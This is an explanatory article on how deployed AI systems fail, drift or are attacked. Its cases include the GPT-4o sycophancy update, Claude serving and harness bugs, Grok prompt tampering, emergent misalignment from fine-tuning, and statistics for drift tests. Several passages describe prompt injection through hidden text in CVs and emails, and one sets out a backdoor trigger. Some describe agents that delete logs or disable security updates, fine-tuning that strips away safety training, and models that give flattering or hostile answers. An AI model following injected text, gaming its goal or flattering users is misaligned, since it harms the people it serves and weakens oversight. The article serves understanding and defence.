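# Unexpected behaviour change, malware and data misuse in deployed AI systems

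## What is a deployed AI system made of, and what can go wrong with it?

A deployed AI system is an artificial intelligence model in use, together with the software that runs it, its standing instructions, the files and databases it can read, the tools it can use, and the logs of its work. Many of these systems use a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text (a "token") from the text so far. Companies build these models into chatbots, search tools, office software, and agents, which are AI systems that use tools to take actions such as sending mail or running code.

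A deployed AI system may fail, or its answers may change from one week to the next. Malicious code or instructions may get into it. People may take the data it holds, or use that data in ways its owners never agreed to. Security specialists have dealt with similar problems for decades, and in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six national cyber agencies urge organisations to handle AI within their existing security frameworks. Some of the problems are new, however, and these come from the model.

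An AI product may involve up to three companies. The provider makes the model, the host runs it on its servers, and the deployer builds a product on it. Microsoft, for instance, offers models from the AI company Anthropic in its office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot. During the rollout, Microsoft excluded those models from its EU Data Boundary, the commitment to process European customers' data within Europe, and turned them off by default for those customers. The choice of provider thus affected where a customer's data could go.

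### One request through an email assistant

Suppose an office worker asks an AI email assistant to answer a supplier's question about an unpaid invoice. The worker types one sentence, but the harness (the software that manages the model's context, settings and tools) gives the model a far longer text, put together from several places.

That text begins with the system prompt, the deployer's standing instructions for every conversation. It may be trusted more than other input, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The deployer stores the system prompt and can rewrite it at any time, as can any employee with access to the file. The worker usually doesn't see it. Editing one line can change how the assistant behaves for every user at once, without any change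 to the model.

Next the harness looks for relevant material, in this case the supplier's message, earlier mail and the invoice. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. A separate search system finds documents and adds them to the model's context, the text the model can take into account for this answer. Microsoft says Copilot searches through Microsoft Graph, the company's interface to a customer's mail, chats and files, and reaches only what the signed-in user may open. That rule doesn't restrict who can write the material. Colleagues can edit a shared file, and anyone who knows the worker's address can send a message to the inbox, so part of the text on which the model will act here was written by the supplier.

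Many assistants also have a memory, which holds notes about the user from earlier conversations. Copilot keeps these notes in a hidden folder of the user's mailbox, according to Microsoft's documentation of the preview feature as of May 2026. A saved memory stays until someone deletes it, even if the user has deleted the chat it came from. Administrators can search and delete memories, but they cannot restrict what kind of information is saved, and the audit log does not record changes to memory. In August, Microsoft (2026) listed retention and version history for memory as "in development". Without version history, an investigator who finds an odd memory may struggle to establish what it replaced.

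The assembled text then goes to the model. The model's weights are the numbers that training produced; they store what it has learned and determine how it responds. Answering the worker does not change the weights, but the provider can change them through further training. A deployer can sometimes do so too, through a fine-tuning service (extra training on a narrower set of examples), and anyone can modify their own copy of a model whose weights are public. The host can also replace one version with another under the same name, sometimes as a silent update, with no public notice giving the version and date.

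The model outputs only text. If that text names a tool and supplies its inputs, such as an address and a message for the mail-sending function, the harness runs the tool and feeds the result back to the model for the next round. This loop makes the assistant an agent. The deployer or the customer's administrator decides which tools to connect and with what permissions, but a tool's maker can change how it works. Data can flow both ways through the connection. According to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may send a connected app relevant conversation content and, if the user has memory switched on, existing memories. OpenAI also says that information from a connected Gmail account may help personalise ChatGPT.

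The last part of the system is the log. Microsoft says Copilot's record of an exchange contains the prompt, the response and citations to the material the response drew on. This record is also stored in a hidden mailbox folder that compliance staff can search. In Microsoft's example, a customer sets messages to be deleted after one day, but permanent deletion can take 16 days. A legal hold suspends deletion altogether. By this point, the invoice figures may be in the mailbox, a memory, the log and a connected app's own records, under different rules about who may read, change or delete them.

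### Two differences from ordinary software

Most of the parts along this route are ordinary software. The model is the exception.

Programmers write conventional software line by line, so with enough patience someone can trace a wrong result to a particular line and correct it. A model's behaviour comes instead from machine learning, which *AI and cyber security*, a guide for managers from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes as a computer system finding patterns in data without a human explicitly programming it to. A language model is trained on so much text that developers cannot filter all of it, and some incorrect material is likely to get in. Training produces an enormous set of numbers, called weights, and no engineer can point to the ones that hold the rule for answering suppliers. Vassilev and colleagues write that organisations may therefore be unable to audit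 weights for hidden weaknesses in the way they can often audit open-source code. They can test the model, but only on the inputs that testers think to try.

The other difference is that the model takes in all the text that the harness assembled as one stream, though it contains both instructions (the system prompt, the worker's request) and data (the supplier's email). *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C, a technical director at the NCSC, describes a recruitment system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may comply. The hidden sentence is a prompt injection, meaning text in a document, message or web page that an AI system wrongly follows as an instruction.

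Vassilev and colleagues liken prompt injection to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and a badly written site runs them. David C considers the comparison dangerous, because SQL injection can be cured. With parameterised queries, the database engine treats a user's input as data whatever it contains. A language model only predicts the next token, so there is nowhere to enforce the same separation between instructions and data. Developers can train the model to prioritise certain instructions, or mark outside text as data, which makes attacks harder but does not create a firm boundary. David C thinks prompt injection may never be completely fixed, and prefers to view the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a privileged program that an outsider tricks into misusing its privileges.

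The two sides nearly agree on the practical point. Vassilev and colleagues also say that current defences do not protect fully, and that designers may do well to assume injection is possible wherever a model processes untrusted text. The damage a stranger's message can do through the email assistant then depends heavily on which actions the harness allows the model's output to trigger.

### Three kinds of trouble

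Security engineers classify harm by the security goal it violates. Integrity means that a system and its data stay correct and serve their intended purpose. Availability means that legitimate users can reach them when needed, and confidentiality means that only those users can see private information.

Failure or changed behaviour damages availability when the assistant stops responding, and integrity when it responds wrongly. Wrong responses are often harder to notice. A broken mail server tends to stop or report an error, but an assistant that has begun to misread invoices still produces fluent replies, so a monitor that checks only whether replies arrive on time will not detect the problem.

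NIST defines malware as software intended to run an unauthorised process that harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. A virus is malware that copies itself into another program. Under one definition in NIST's *virus* glossary entry, it cannot become active until that program runs. According to IEEE's explainer *Worm*, a worm can spread across networks without a host file or any action by a user.

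Ordinary malware can infect an AI system through any of its ordinary parts. Attackers can also use prompt injection, which relies on malicious instructions in plain language rather than program code. Another method is a backdoor, which is behaviour that someone plants in a model and that appears only when a particular trigger is present, such as a certain phrase in the input. Malware and backdoors often arrive through the supply chain, which consists of the outside models, datasets, code packages and services a system depends on. Vassilev and colleagues point out that AI lengthens this chain because developers rely on data from many sources, other companies' models and third-party plugins.

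The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024) distinguishes old weaknesses from new ones by whether they would persist if the AI were absent. A vulnerability in the assistant's web server would persist, so it counts as a software weakness, while a backdoor in the weights exists only because of machine learning.

Data misuse mainly concerns confidentiality. Its most familiar form is exfiltration, which means moving data out of a system without permission. Targets include the worker's mail, the system prompt, the training data and the weights. Vassilev and colleagues define a privacy compromise as unauthorised access. That definition suits a study of attackers, but it omits cases where a company lawfully holds data and uses it for a purpose its customer never allowed. In such cases, every access may have been authorised.

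### Four origins, one symptom

Any of these problems can start with an accident, an insider, an outside attacker or an unexpected choice by the model. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give a hypothetical case of each. An organisation accidentally lets a calendar bot read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. A malicious insider asks an update agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow this, even if the insider's do not. An outside attacker compromises a minor tool that a procurement agent uses, and so gains the agent's power to change contracts and approve payments. An agent whose goal is to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates because they require reboots. The agencies call this last pattern specification gaming, in which an agent meets its goal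 as written but not as intended.

A problem can have more than one origin. In the procurement case, the attacker gets so far because the organisation gave the agent broad access at the start and never reviewed that access.

In the earlier example of the worker with the invoice, the assistant might reply politely to the supplier but attach a file listing the company's payments to all its suppliers. The log would show a single call to the mail-sending tool, made from the worker's account and within the worker's permissions. Any of four sequences of events could have led to that call.

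| Origin | What happened | Where a trace might lie |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | An administrator misfiled the payment list, and the search returned it in place of the invoice | The list of retrieved files |
| Insider | An employee added a line to the system prompt telling the assistant to attach full payment records | The edit history of the system prompt |
| Outside attacker | The supplier's email contained hidden text requesting the list, and the model followed it | The original message, including what the screen does not show |
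| The model's own choice | The worker wanted a thorough answer, and the model selected every file that might bear on the question | Possibly nowhere, since every input was in order |

Each cause calls for a different response. A misfiled list can be moved and a dishonest employee dismissed, but neither step protects against the next email with hidden text. The evidence needed to tell which one occurred is often poor. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that when an attacker works through a trusted agent, the audit log looks legitimate. Some tools run outside the system's monitoring. Where full logs exist, they can be so long and repetitive that the relevant entry is hard to find.

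Engineers try to reproduce faults in ordinary software, but this works less well with an AI agent, which may act differently on prompts that appear identical. The model's output has a random element, and the surrounding context, inbox or files may have changed since the original run. If an investigator repeats the worker's request and gets a harmless reply, that rules out none of the four histories. A closer reconstruction needs the original run's exact context, settings and model version, and the deployer may have only some of these.

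## Why do deployed AI systems fail or change their behaviour without warning?

In the best-documented cases, a company deliberately changed something, usually to improve its product, and its tests missed a side effect. The company may have retrained the model, altered the servers, adjusted the harness or rewritten a line of the system prompt. Users see only the answers, so they can rarely tell which of these happened. An assistant can also get worse when its makers change nothing, because the people and events that supply its inputs have changed.

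### Retraining

Providers continue to train models after release. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that, besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The fault arose in reinforcement learning, a late stage of training. The model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores each response, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weighting shapes the resulting model. For this update OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

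Adding a new training signal can weaken an existing one, even if the existing signal stays the same. Suppose the primary signal gives a candid answer 8 points and a flattering answer 6, while user ratings give the candid answer 5 and the flattering one 9. The primary signal alone favours the candid answer. If the software adds the two scores with equal weight, the flattering answer wins by 15 to 13, and training pushes the model towards flattery. OpenAI believes something similar happened in its GPT‑4o update, where the combined changes weakened the primary signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment and did not blame user ratings alone. The update also included changes to the use of memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. An earlier OpenAI statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gave the simpler explanation that the company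 had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The update generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of test questions, and in an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. But no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI's A/B tests also rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the new reward signal had trained the model to get good ratings of this kind. Such a test can show that users like an answer, but not whether they like it for a bad reason. The only warning came from expert testers, some of whom said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

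OpenAI had not announced the GPT-4o update because it expected the effect to be subtle. It finished the rollout on a Friday and by Sunday had seen enough to act. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began returning ChatGPT to the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new faults. The prompt change had steered the model but left in place the weights that made it prone to flattery, which the rollback replaced.

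Rolling back a model helps less when a habit has built up over several generations. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a harmless example. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers, and later models used it even more. The source was a reward signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality. The signal tended to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins or gremlins. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin".

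OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet the model's habit of mentioning goblins grew by nearly the same proportion in samples without them. OpenAI thinks later training reinforced the habit because some of the model's own goblin-filled answers became training examples. The company withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026 and removed the reward. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then and also had the habit, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding agent, Codex, to suppress it.

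### Serving infrastructure

A model's answers can get worse even when its weights don't change. In August and September 2025, three separate faults affected the servers behind Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic didn't open an investigation until late in the month. Its report, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, gives an unusually full account of the faults.

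On 5 August, some requests to the model Sonnet 4 began going by mistake to servers set up for an upcoming version that could take in a million tokens of context. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing (the spreading of requests among servers) sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and the share peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August.

Those percentages understate how many people were affected. A user whose request had gone to a wrong server was likely to have follow-up messages sent there too, and about 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted. The rate also varied by host, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 traffic on Amazon's Bedrock service but staying below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

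The other two faults were in the step that turns the model's calculations into text. For each new token, the model computes a probability for every candidate, and the serving software picks one at random from the more likely ones. A configuration error on 25 August occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit. A user who asked a question in English might find Thai characters in the reply, and a programmer might get code with an obvious syntax error. Anthropic reversed the configuration change on 2 September.

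The last fault affected one type of chip, Google's TPU. Parts of the probability calculation ran at 16-bit precision and others at 32-bit, so they could give different results for which token was most probable. As a result, the most probable token was sometimes dropped from consideration. Anthropic patched a symptom of this in December 2024. In late August 2025, its engineers deployed new code that they believed fixed the cause, and they removed the patch. They did not know that the patch had also been hiding a bug in a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results.

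This bug appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated factors, including whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt might work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the bug in its Haiku 3.5 model. It could not reproduce the bug in Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution.

Several things slowed the diagnosis. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the damage barely showed in Anthropic's evaluations. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations where the faults appeared. The three faults also had different symptoms on different platforms, and when complaints jumped on 29 August, the team did not immediately connect them with a standard load-balancing change. Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. Outsiders cannot check this directly, because an intermittent fault and a deliberate cut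 in quality can produce similar answers.

### The harness

In March and April 2026, users again reported that Claude Code had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the problems to three changes to the software around the model. This time the servers were working properly, and developers who called the same models directly through Anthropic's programming interface were unaffected.

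The first change was deliberate. Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and an effort setting controls how much they write. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium because some users waited so long at the high setting that the screen seemed frozen. Internal tests had found that medium effort was slightly less capable but much faster. Anthropic explained the change in a dialog box and let users reverse it, but most kept the new default, and some complained that the agent had become less intelligent. The company restored the high default on 7 April.

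The second change contained a programming error. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the model has a record of why it made its previous edits. On 26 March, to save money and time, Anthropic released a change meant to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, it cleared the reasoning on every later turn. The model kept editing files with less and less record of why it had made earlier edits, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. Anthropic thinks the error also made customers reach their usage limits faster, because the shortened conversations no longer matched the stored copies that reduce the cost of repeated requests. Human and automated code review and several kinds of testing had missed the error, and two unrelated internal experiments made it harder for staff to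 find. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.

The third change was an instruction in Claude Code's system prompt that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Anthropic added it because Opus 4.7, a model it was about to release, tended to write at length. Several weeks of internal testing showed no loss of quality, and the instruction went live on 16 April. During the investigation, engineers removed lines of the system prompt to measure the effect of each (ablation), using a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop with the instruction in place, for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

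A 3% drop on one evaluation is small enough that an individual programmer could easily blame it on a bad day. But it came on top of other changes, which had reached different groups of users on different dates, and Anthropic says the combined effect looked like broad, inconsistent degradation. The company had begun investigating complaints in early March, before two of the three causes existed.

### Standing instructions

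Two incidents in 2025 show that a change of instructions can have much larger effects. Both involved Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that replies publicly on the social network X when users tag it.

For several hours on 14 May, Grok answered questions about baseball salaries and healthcare cuts with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said that someone had changed the bot's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes the company's admission that its review process for prompt changes "was circumvented". Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* points out that xAI did not say who made the change.

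In an earlier incident in February, users found that Grok had instructions to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. According to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), an xAI engineer attributed that edit to an employee who thought it would help. After the May incident, xAI promised to publish its system prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

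The explanation that an edited prompt caused Grok's behaviour in May is fairly well supported, though incomplete. The behaviour stopped within hours, which fits an edited prompt much better than retrained weights, and two computer scientists who spoke to the news site 404 Media also pointed to the prompt. One user also received a reply from Grok stating that its instructions had changed, with the alleged text included. Platformer rightly gave that reply little weight, because chatbots' explanations of their own behaviour are often made up.

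The cause of the July incident is harder to settle. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". In a statement reported in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI said that an update to code "upstream" of the bot had accidentally restored old instructions at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The instructions were to be blunt, not to fear offending the politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering, and to keep replies engaging. Grok therefore continued in the same manner in threads that already contained hateful posts. The instructions were live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. The company said it had identified the responsible lines through ablations and that the underlying language model was not the cause.

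Others doubted xAI's account. Two months earlier, xAI had begun publishing Grok's prompts so that outsiders could inspect them, but Willison (2025) noticed in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about offending people is missing from the published history. xAI's account could still be true, because the old text may have entered through different code, but in that case the published prompts did not include all of Grok's instructions.

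Another possible cause was an instruction xAI had openly added over the preceding weekend, which told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed it on the Tuesday of the scandal. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) linked the behaviour to that instruction. According to xAI's timeline, both sets of instructions were active in the early hours of 8 July, so the timing alone can't show which set caused the behaviour.

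In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, Solomon Messing, a researcher at New York University, doubted that a system prompt was the main cause. He argued that a change in training was more likely, particularly as the system prompt did not explicitly forbid the bot to say things that Nazis would say. He spoke before xAI published its full explanation. *xAI apologizes for Grok’s extremist & antisemitic posts* (Ha, 2025) reported that the historian Angus Johnston rejected the idea that users had simply manipulated Grok into its posts, and called the company's explanations "easily falsified".

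xAI's story accounts well for the abrupt start and end. It accounts less well for the replies in which Grok brought up Nazi themes without any prompting, since a bot that copies the tone of a hateful thread needs a hateful thread to copy. Messing's argument and xAI's may both be partly right. An instruction to be provocative can only bring out what training has left within the model's reach, and a model with stronger training against hate speech might have taken the same lines more mildly.

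### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour in unrelated areas, which the company doing the fine-tuning usually does not expect. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of insecure computer code, and the model then gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as that AI should enslave humanity. Nobody had planted a trigger, as an attacker does with a backdoor. The effect was slight when the researchers presented the same code as serving an educational purpose, so the code alone does not explain the change. They called this emergent misalignment. A misaligned model is one whose behaviour departs from what its makers intend and from ordinary human values.

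Fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it misaligned in other ways, but the size of the effect varies a great deal. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original team's best-known figure, about 20% misaligned answers, came from eight questions selected after the fact for interesting behaviour. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. In a much larger test, Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned each model once on insecure code and once on secure code, had both versions complete 240 sentence openings, and used another AI model to score the completions from 0 to 10. Given an opening in which the speaker has been betrayed by a trusted person, a model trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while its counterpart trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun.

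GPT-4o again showed the effect. Of 12 models with public weights, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed it in both training runs. Each has more than 200 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Three others showed it in one run. The smaller models mostly did not show it, which fits earlier results. The Qwen 2.5 models in the original study were relatively unaffected, and in Dickson's 2025 study of nine open models, misaligned answers rose only from 0.07% to 0.68%.

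Models that resist becoming misaligned when trained on insecure code can still become misaligned when trained on other data. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead, all 12 models they trained became misaligned by their measure. Part of that result is close to what the training taught directly, because the test sentences also concern safety and harm. Kaplan (2026) notes in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that other researchers have also made a small Qwen 2.5 model misaligned by training it on bad medical advice.

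Researchers disagree about the mechanism. Some think the training strengthens a character already latent in the model. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers rewarded OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini for incorrect advice. The model's written reasoning then sometimes referred to a persona other than ChatGPT, such as a "bad boy". Others think fine-tuning weakens earlier safety training. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models with better initial scores tended to fall further, which supports this second explanation, though they concede that such models may be more sensitive to fine-tuning of any kind.

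For a company that has to fine-tune a model, when misalignment appears during training matters more than what causes it. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and found that it usually learned the coding task before becoming misaligned. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, stopping early avoided the problem and kept at least 90% of the task performance. OpenAI's fine-tuning service does not give customers those intermediate copies, so the researchers trained GPT-4o in much smaller steps, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment. Early stopping worked less well for the medical data, where misalignment appeared so early that no stopping point avoided it while keeping 90% of the task performance.

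Few businesses would deliberately choose harmful data, as these researchers did, but harmless data can also do a different kind of damage. According to research summarised in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), fine-tuning on as few as 100 benign examples can severely weaken a model's safety training, so that it complies with requests it used to refuse. Screening the training data for toxic content will not catch this, because the examples contain none.

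Kaplan's experiments suggest that changing a reasoning setting, like the effort setting in the Claude Code case, can expose the effects of earlier fine-tuning. He fine-tuned a small reasoning model, Qwen3.5-9B, on mixtures of good and subtly harmful medical advice. With reasoning switched on, its answers hardly differed from those of a model trained on good advice alone, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same fine-tuned models gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share rose. Kaplan tested two small open models, only one of which could reason, so the result may not carry over to large commercial systems. If it does, an operator who turns off reasoning to save money could expose a change that fine-tuning had made months earlier.

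### Changed inputs

A system can also fail with every component intact if the data it receives in use differ from the data it was trained on, which is called distribution shift. A predictive model learns from past data how often an outcome *y*, such as an infection, goes with an observation *x*, such as a fever. The mix of observations, P(*x*), may change, as when a hospital starts to admit older patients. Or the relationship between *x* and *y*, P(*y*|*x*), may change, so that the same fever now points to a different illness. The second kind is more dangerous because each input looks familiar even though the learned rule is wrong.

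The University of Michigan's hospital used a model from the health software company Epic Systems to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In April 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, the hospital had to switch it off because it was raising too many false alarms. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) explains that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis on which the model relied. Wong and colleagues (2021) counted the same model's alerts at 24 US hospitals and found that the daily total rose by 43% around the arrival of COVID-19, while the number of patients in the hospitals fell by 35%. Some of the extra patients flagged were no doubt gravely ill, so the count alone doesn't give the number of false alarms.

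Language models have the same problem when facts change after their training data ends. Platformer reported that in May 2025, Claude's system prompt included a line telling it to recognise Donald Trump as president, because the model's knowledge ended in October 2024. Adding a line works when a single fact has changed and everybody knows it. Staff at the Michigan hospital could not make a similar fix because they first had to work out what the model was getting wrong.

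### Common features and differences

| Case | What changed | Did the weights change? | How long it lasted | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Reward signals in training | Yes | About five days | Prompt edit, then rollback |
| Claude misrouting, 2025 | Path of requests to servers | No | From 5 August into September | Corrected routing |
| Claude Code reasoning bug, 2026 | Record of earlier reasoning | No | 15 days | Corrected code |
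| Claude Code length limit, 2026 | One instruction | No | Four days | Instruction withdrawn |
| Grok, July 2025 | Old instructions restored, by xAI's account | No, by xAI's account | 16 hours | Bot disabled, code removed |
| Sepsis alerts, 2020 | Patients and their illnesses | No | Until the hospital acted | Model switched off |

OpenAI tested the GPT-4o update before release, as Anthropic did all three Claude Code changes, and Anthropic also routinely tests changes to its servers. However, the tests either did not measure what went wrong or measured it too coarsely. User complaints played a large part in uncovering the faults at both companies, although early ones were hard to distinguish from the complaints any product receives.

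How long a fault lasted depended more on how noticeable it was than on how hard it was to repair. Grok's praise of Hitler was public and unmistakable, and xAI took the bot down within a day. Under 1% of Claude's requests were misrouted for weeks, though the repair was a correction to routing logic. The length limit in Claude Code is only a partial exception, because Anthropic found it in four days when its engineers were already looking for the causes of earlier complaints.

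The cases differ most in what a deployer could have done about them. A deployer that builds on a snapshot, one fixed version of a model, avoids an update like the one to GPT-4o, at least until the provider retires that version. A snapshot does not protect against misrouted requests or faulty token selection, because those faults occur while the version stays the same. It also does not help with distribution shift, because the fixed version itself goes out of date.

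## How can users and operators tell that a model has changed?

People who use a model every day are often the first to suspect that it has changed, but their impressions are weak evidence because even an unchanged model's answers vary from run to run, and users find more of its limitations the longer they use it. Behavioural drift is a change over time in how a system responds to the same kind of request. To establish it, someone has to put the same questions to the old and new versions and show that the answers differ by more than chance.

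### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then the models behind ChatGPT, on eight tasks. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. The share of its programs that ran exactly as written fell from 52% to 10%, and the share of opinion-survey questions it answered fell from 97.6% to 22.1%. However, GPT-3.5 became much better with prime numbers, and GPT-4's accuracy on a Wikipedia-search task rose from 1.2% to 37.8%, partly because in March it had failed to use the required answer format.

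The researchers also ran the survey twice on each version of GPT-3.5, which gives an idea of how much of this could be chance. The March version's answers differed between runs on 2.8% of the questions, and the June version's differed on 7.0%. Between the two versions, 27% of the answers changed.

Many readers took the study as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the study had measured not capability but behaviour, which providers alter easily and often through fine-tuning. The programming result supports them. By June, GPT-4 had begun to put formatting marks around its code, despite an instruction to output only code, and the marks stopped the code from running. When Chen and colleagues removed the marks for a revised version of the paper, the share of correct programs rose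 from 52% in March to 70% in June.

The prime-number result is harder to interpret. The original test used 500 prime numbers and no composites. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always "composite". The apparent collapse in ability was therefore a change of guess. The March version's 84% comes from the revised paper, which uses 500 numbers of each kind. However, about two-thirds of the composite numbers in the range end in an even digit or a 5. A model that answered "prime" unless the last digit ruled it out would also score about 84%, so the figure does not show that the March version was checking divisors.

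This dispute made little difference to a company whose software ran GPT-4's code automatically, because its product broke whichever side was right. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about applications built on changing models. That July, OpenAI employees acknowledged that "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse", according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

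### How a drift test works

A tester begins with a fixed set of questions and a rule for scoring the answers. Both versions of the model then answer every question several times under the same settings, because a model can give different answers to the same question.

The tester also needs a number that expresses how far the versions differ. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a framework for judging whole deployments, propose this one for successive versions *t* and *t*+1:

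*D* = Pr[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)]

Here *x* is a request drawn from the system's normal traffic, and *g*ₜ(*x*) is the type of outcome version *t* produces for it, such as an answer, a refusal, a referral to a person or an authorised action. *D* is the probability that an update changes the type of outcome. If it changes for 40 of 1,000 test requests, the estimate of *D* is 4%.

The statistic *D* misses any change in what an answer says, as long as the system still answers. An email assistant that started misreading invoices would have a *D* of zero, so Abbas and colleagues advise scoring correctness separately. *D* also doesn't show whether a change made the system better or worse. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4 questions from the US medical licensing exam, its accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 82.4% although 12.2% of its answers changed, because the June version corrected some of the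 earlier version's mistakes and made new ones.

Randomness can also make an unchanged model appear to have changed. If a model refuses a certain borderline request 10% of the time, two runs of it will end differently with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%. Testers therefore run a null test, in which they sample one version twice and compare the two samples exactly as they would compare two versions. Any difference between these samples is noise, so a difference between versions has to be clearly larger to count as evidence of change.

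If the test finds no drift, the change may still have been too small for it to detect. A useful report therefore states how large a change could still be consistent with the data. Kaplan, who ran experiments on fine-tuned models, does this by giving the smallest range centred on zero that contains the 90% confidence interval. In two of his comparisons, the share of well-behaved answers appeared to fall by 1.2 and 2.2 percentage points, and neither fall was distinguishable from zero. The range extended only 2.9 points either side of zero in the first comparison, which is fairly good evidence of stability, but 8.6 points in the second, which leaves room for a serious change.

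### How many answers a test needs

Suppose a deployer's assistant gets 5% of questions wrong, and the deployer wants to know if an update raises this to 8%. By convention, the test should raise a false alarm about an unchanged model only 5% of the time (the significance level) and should detect a real rise of this size 80% of the time (the power). The number of independent answers needed from each version is approximately

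*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.92) / (0.08 − 0.05)² ≈ 1,060

The values 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the 5% level and the 80% power. The middle bracket measures the chance variation in the two versions' answers. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting a rise half as large takes roughly four times as many answers.

Good questions take a lot of work to write, so testers often reword each one several times. Answers to different wordings of one question tend to be right or wrong together, so each adds less information than an answer to a new question. With *m* wordings and a correlation *ρ* between their answers, the required number of answers grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. Six wordings with a correlation of 0.5 give a factor of 3.5, so the deployer needs about 3,700 answers from each version, spread over about 620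 questions. This is fewer questions than if each were asked in only one wording, but far more answers. Kaplan found factors of up to 3.0 in his data.

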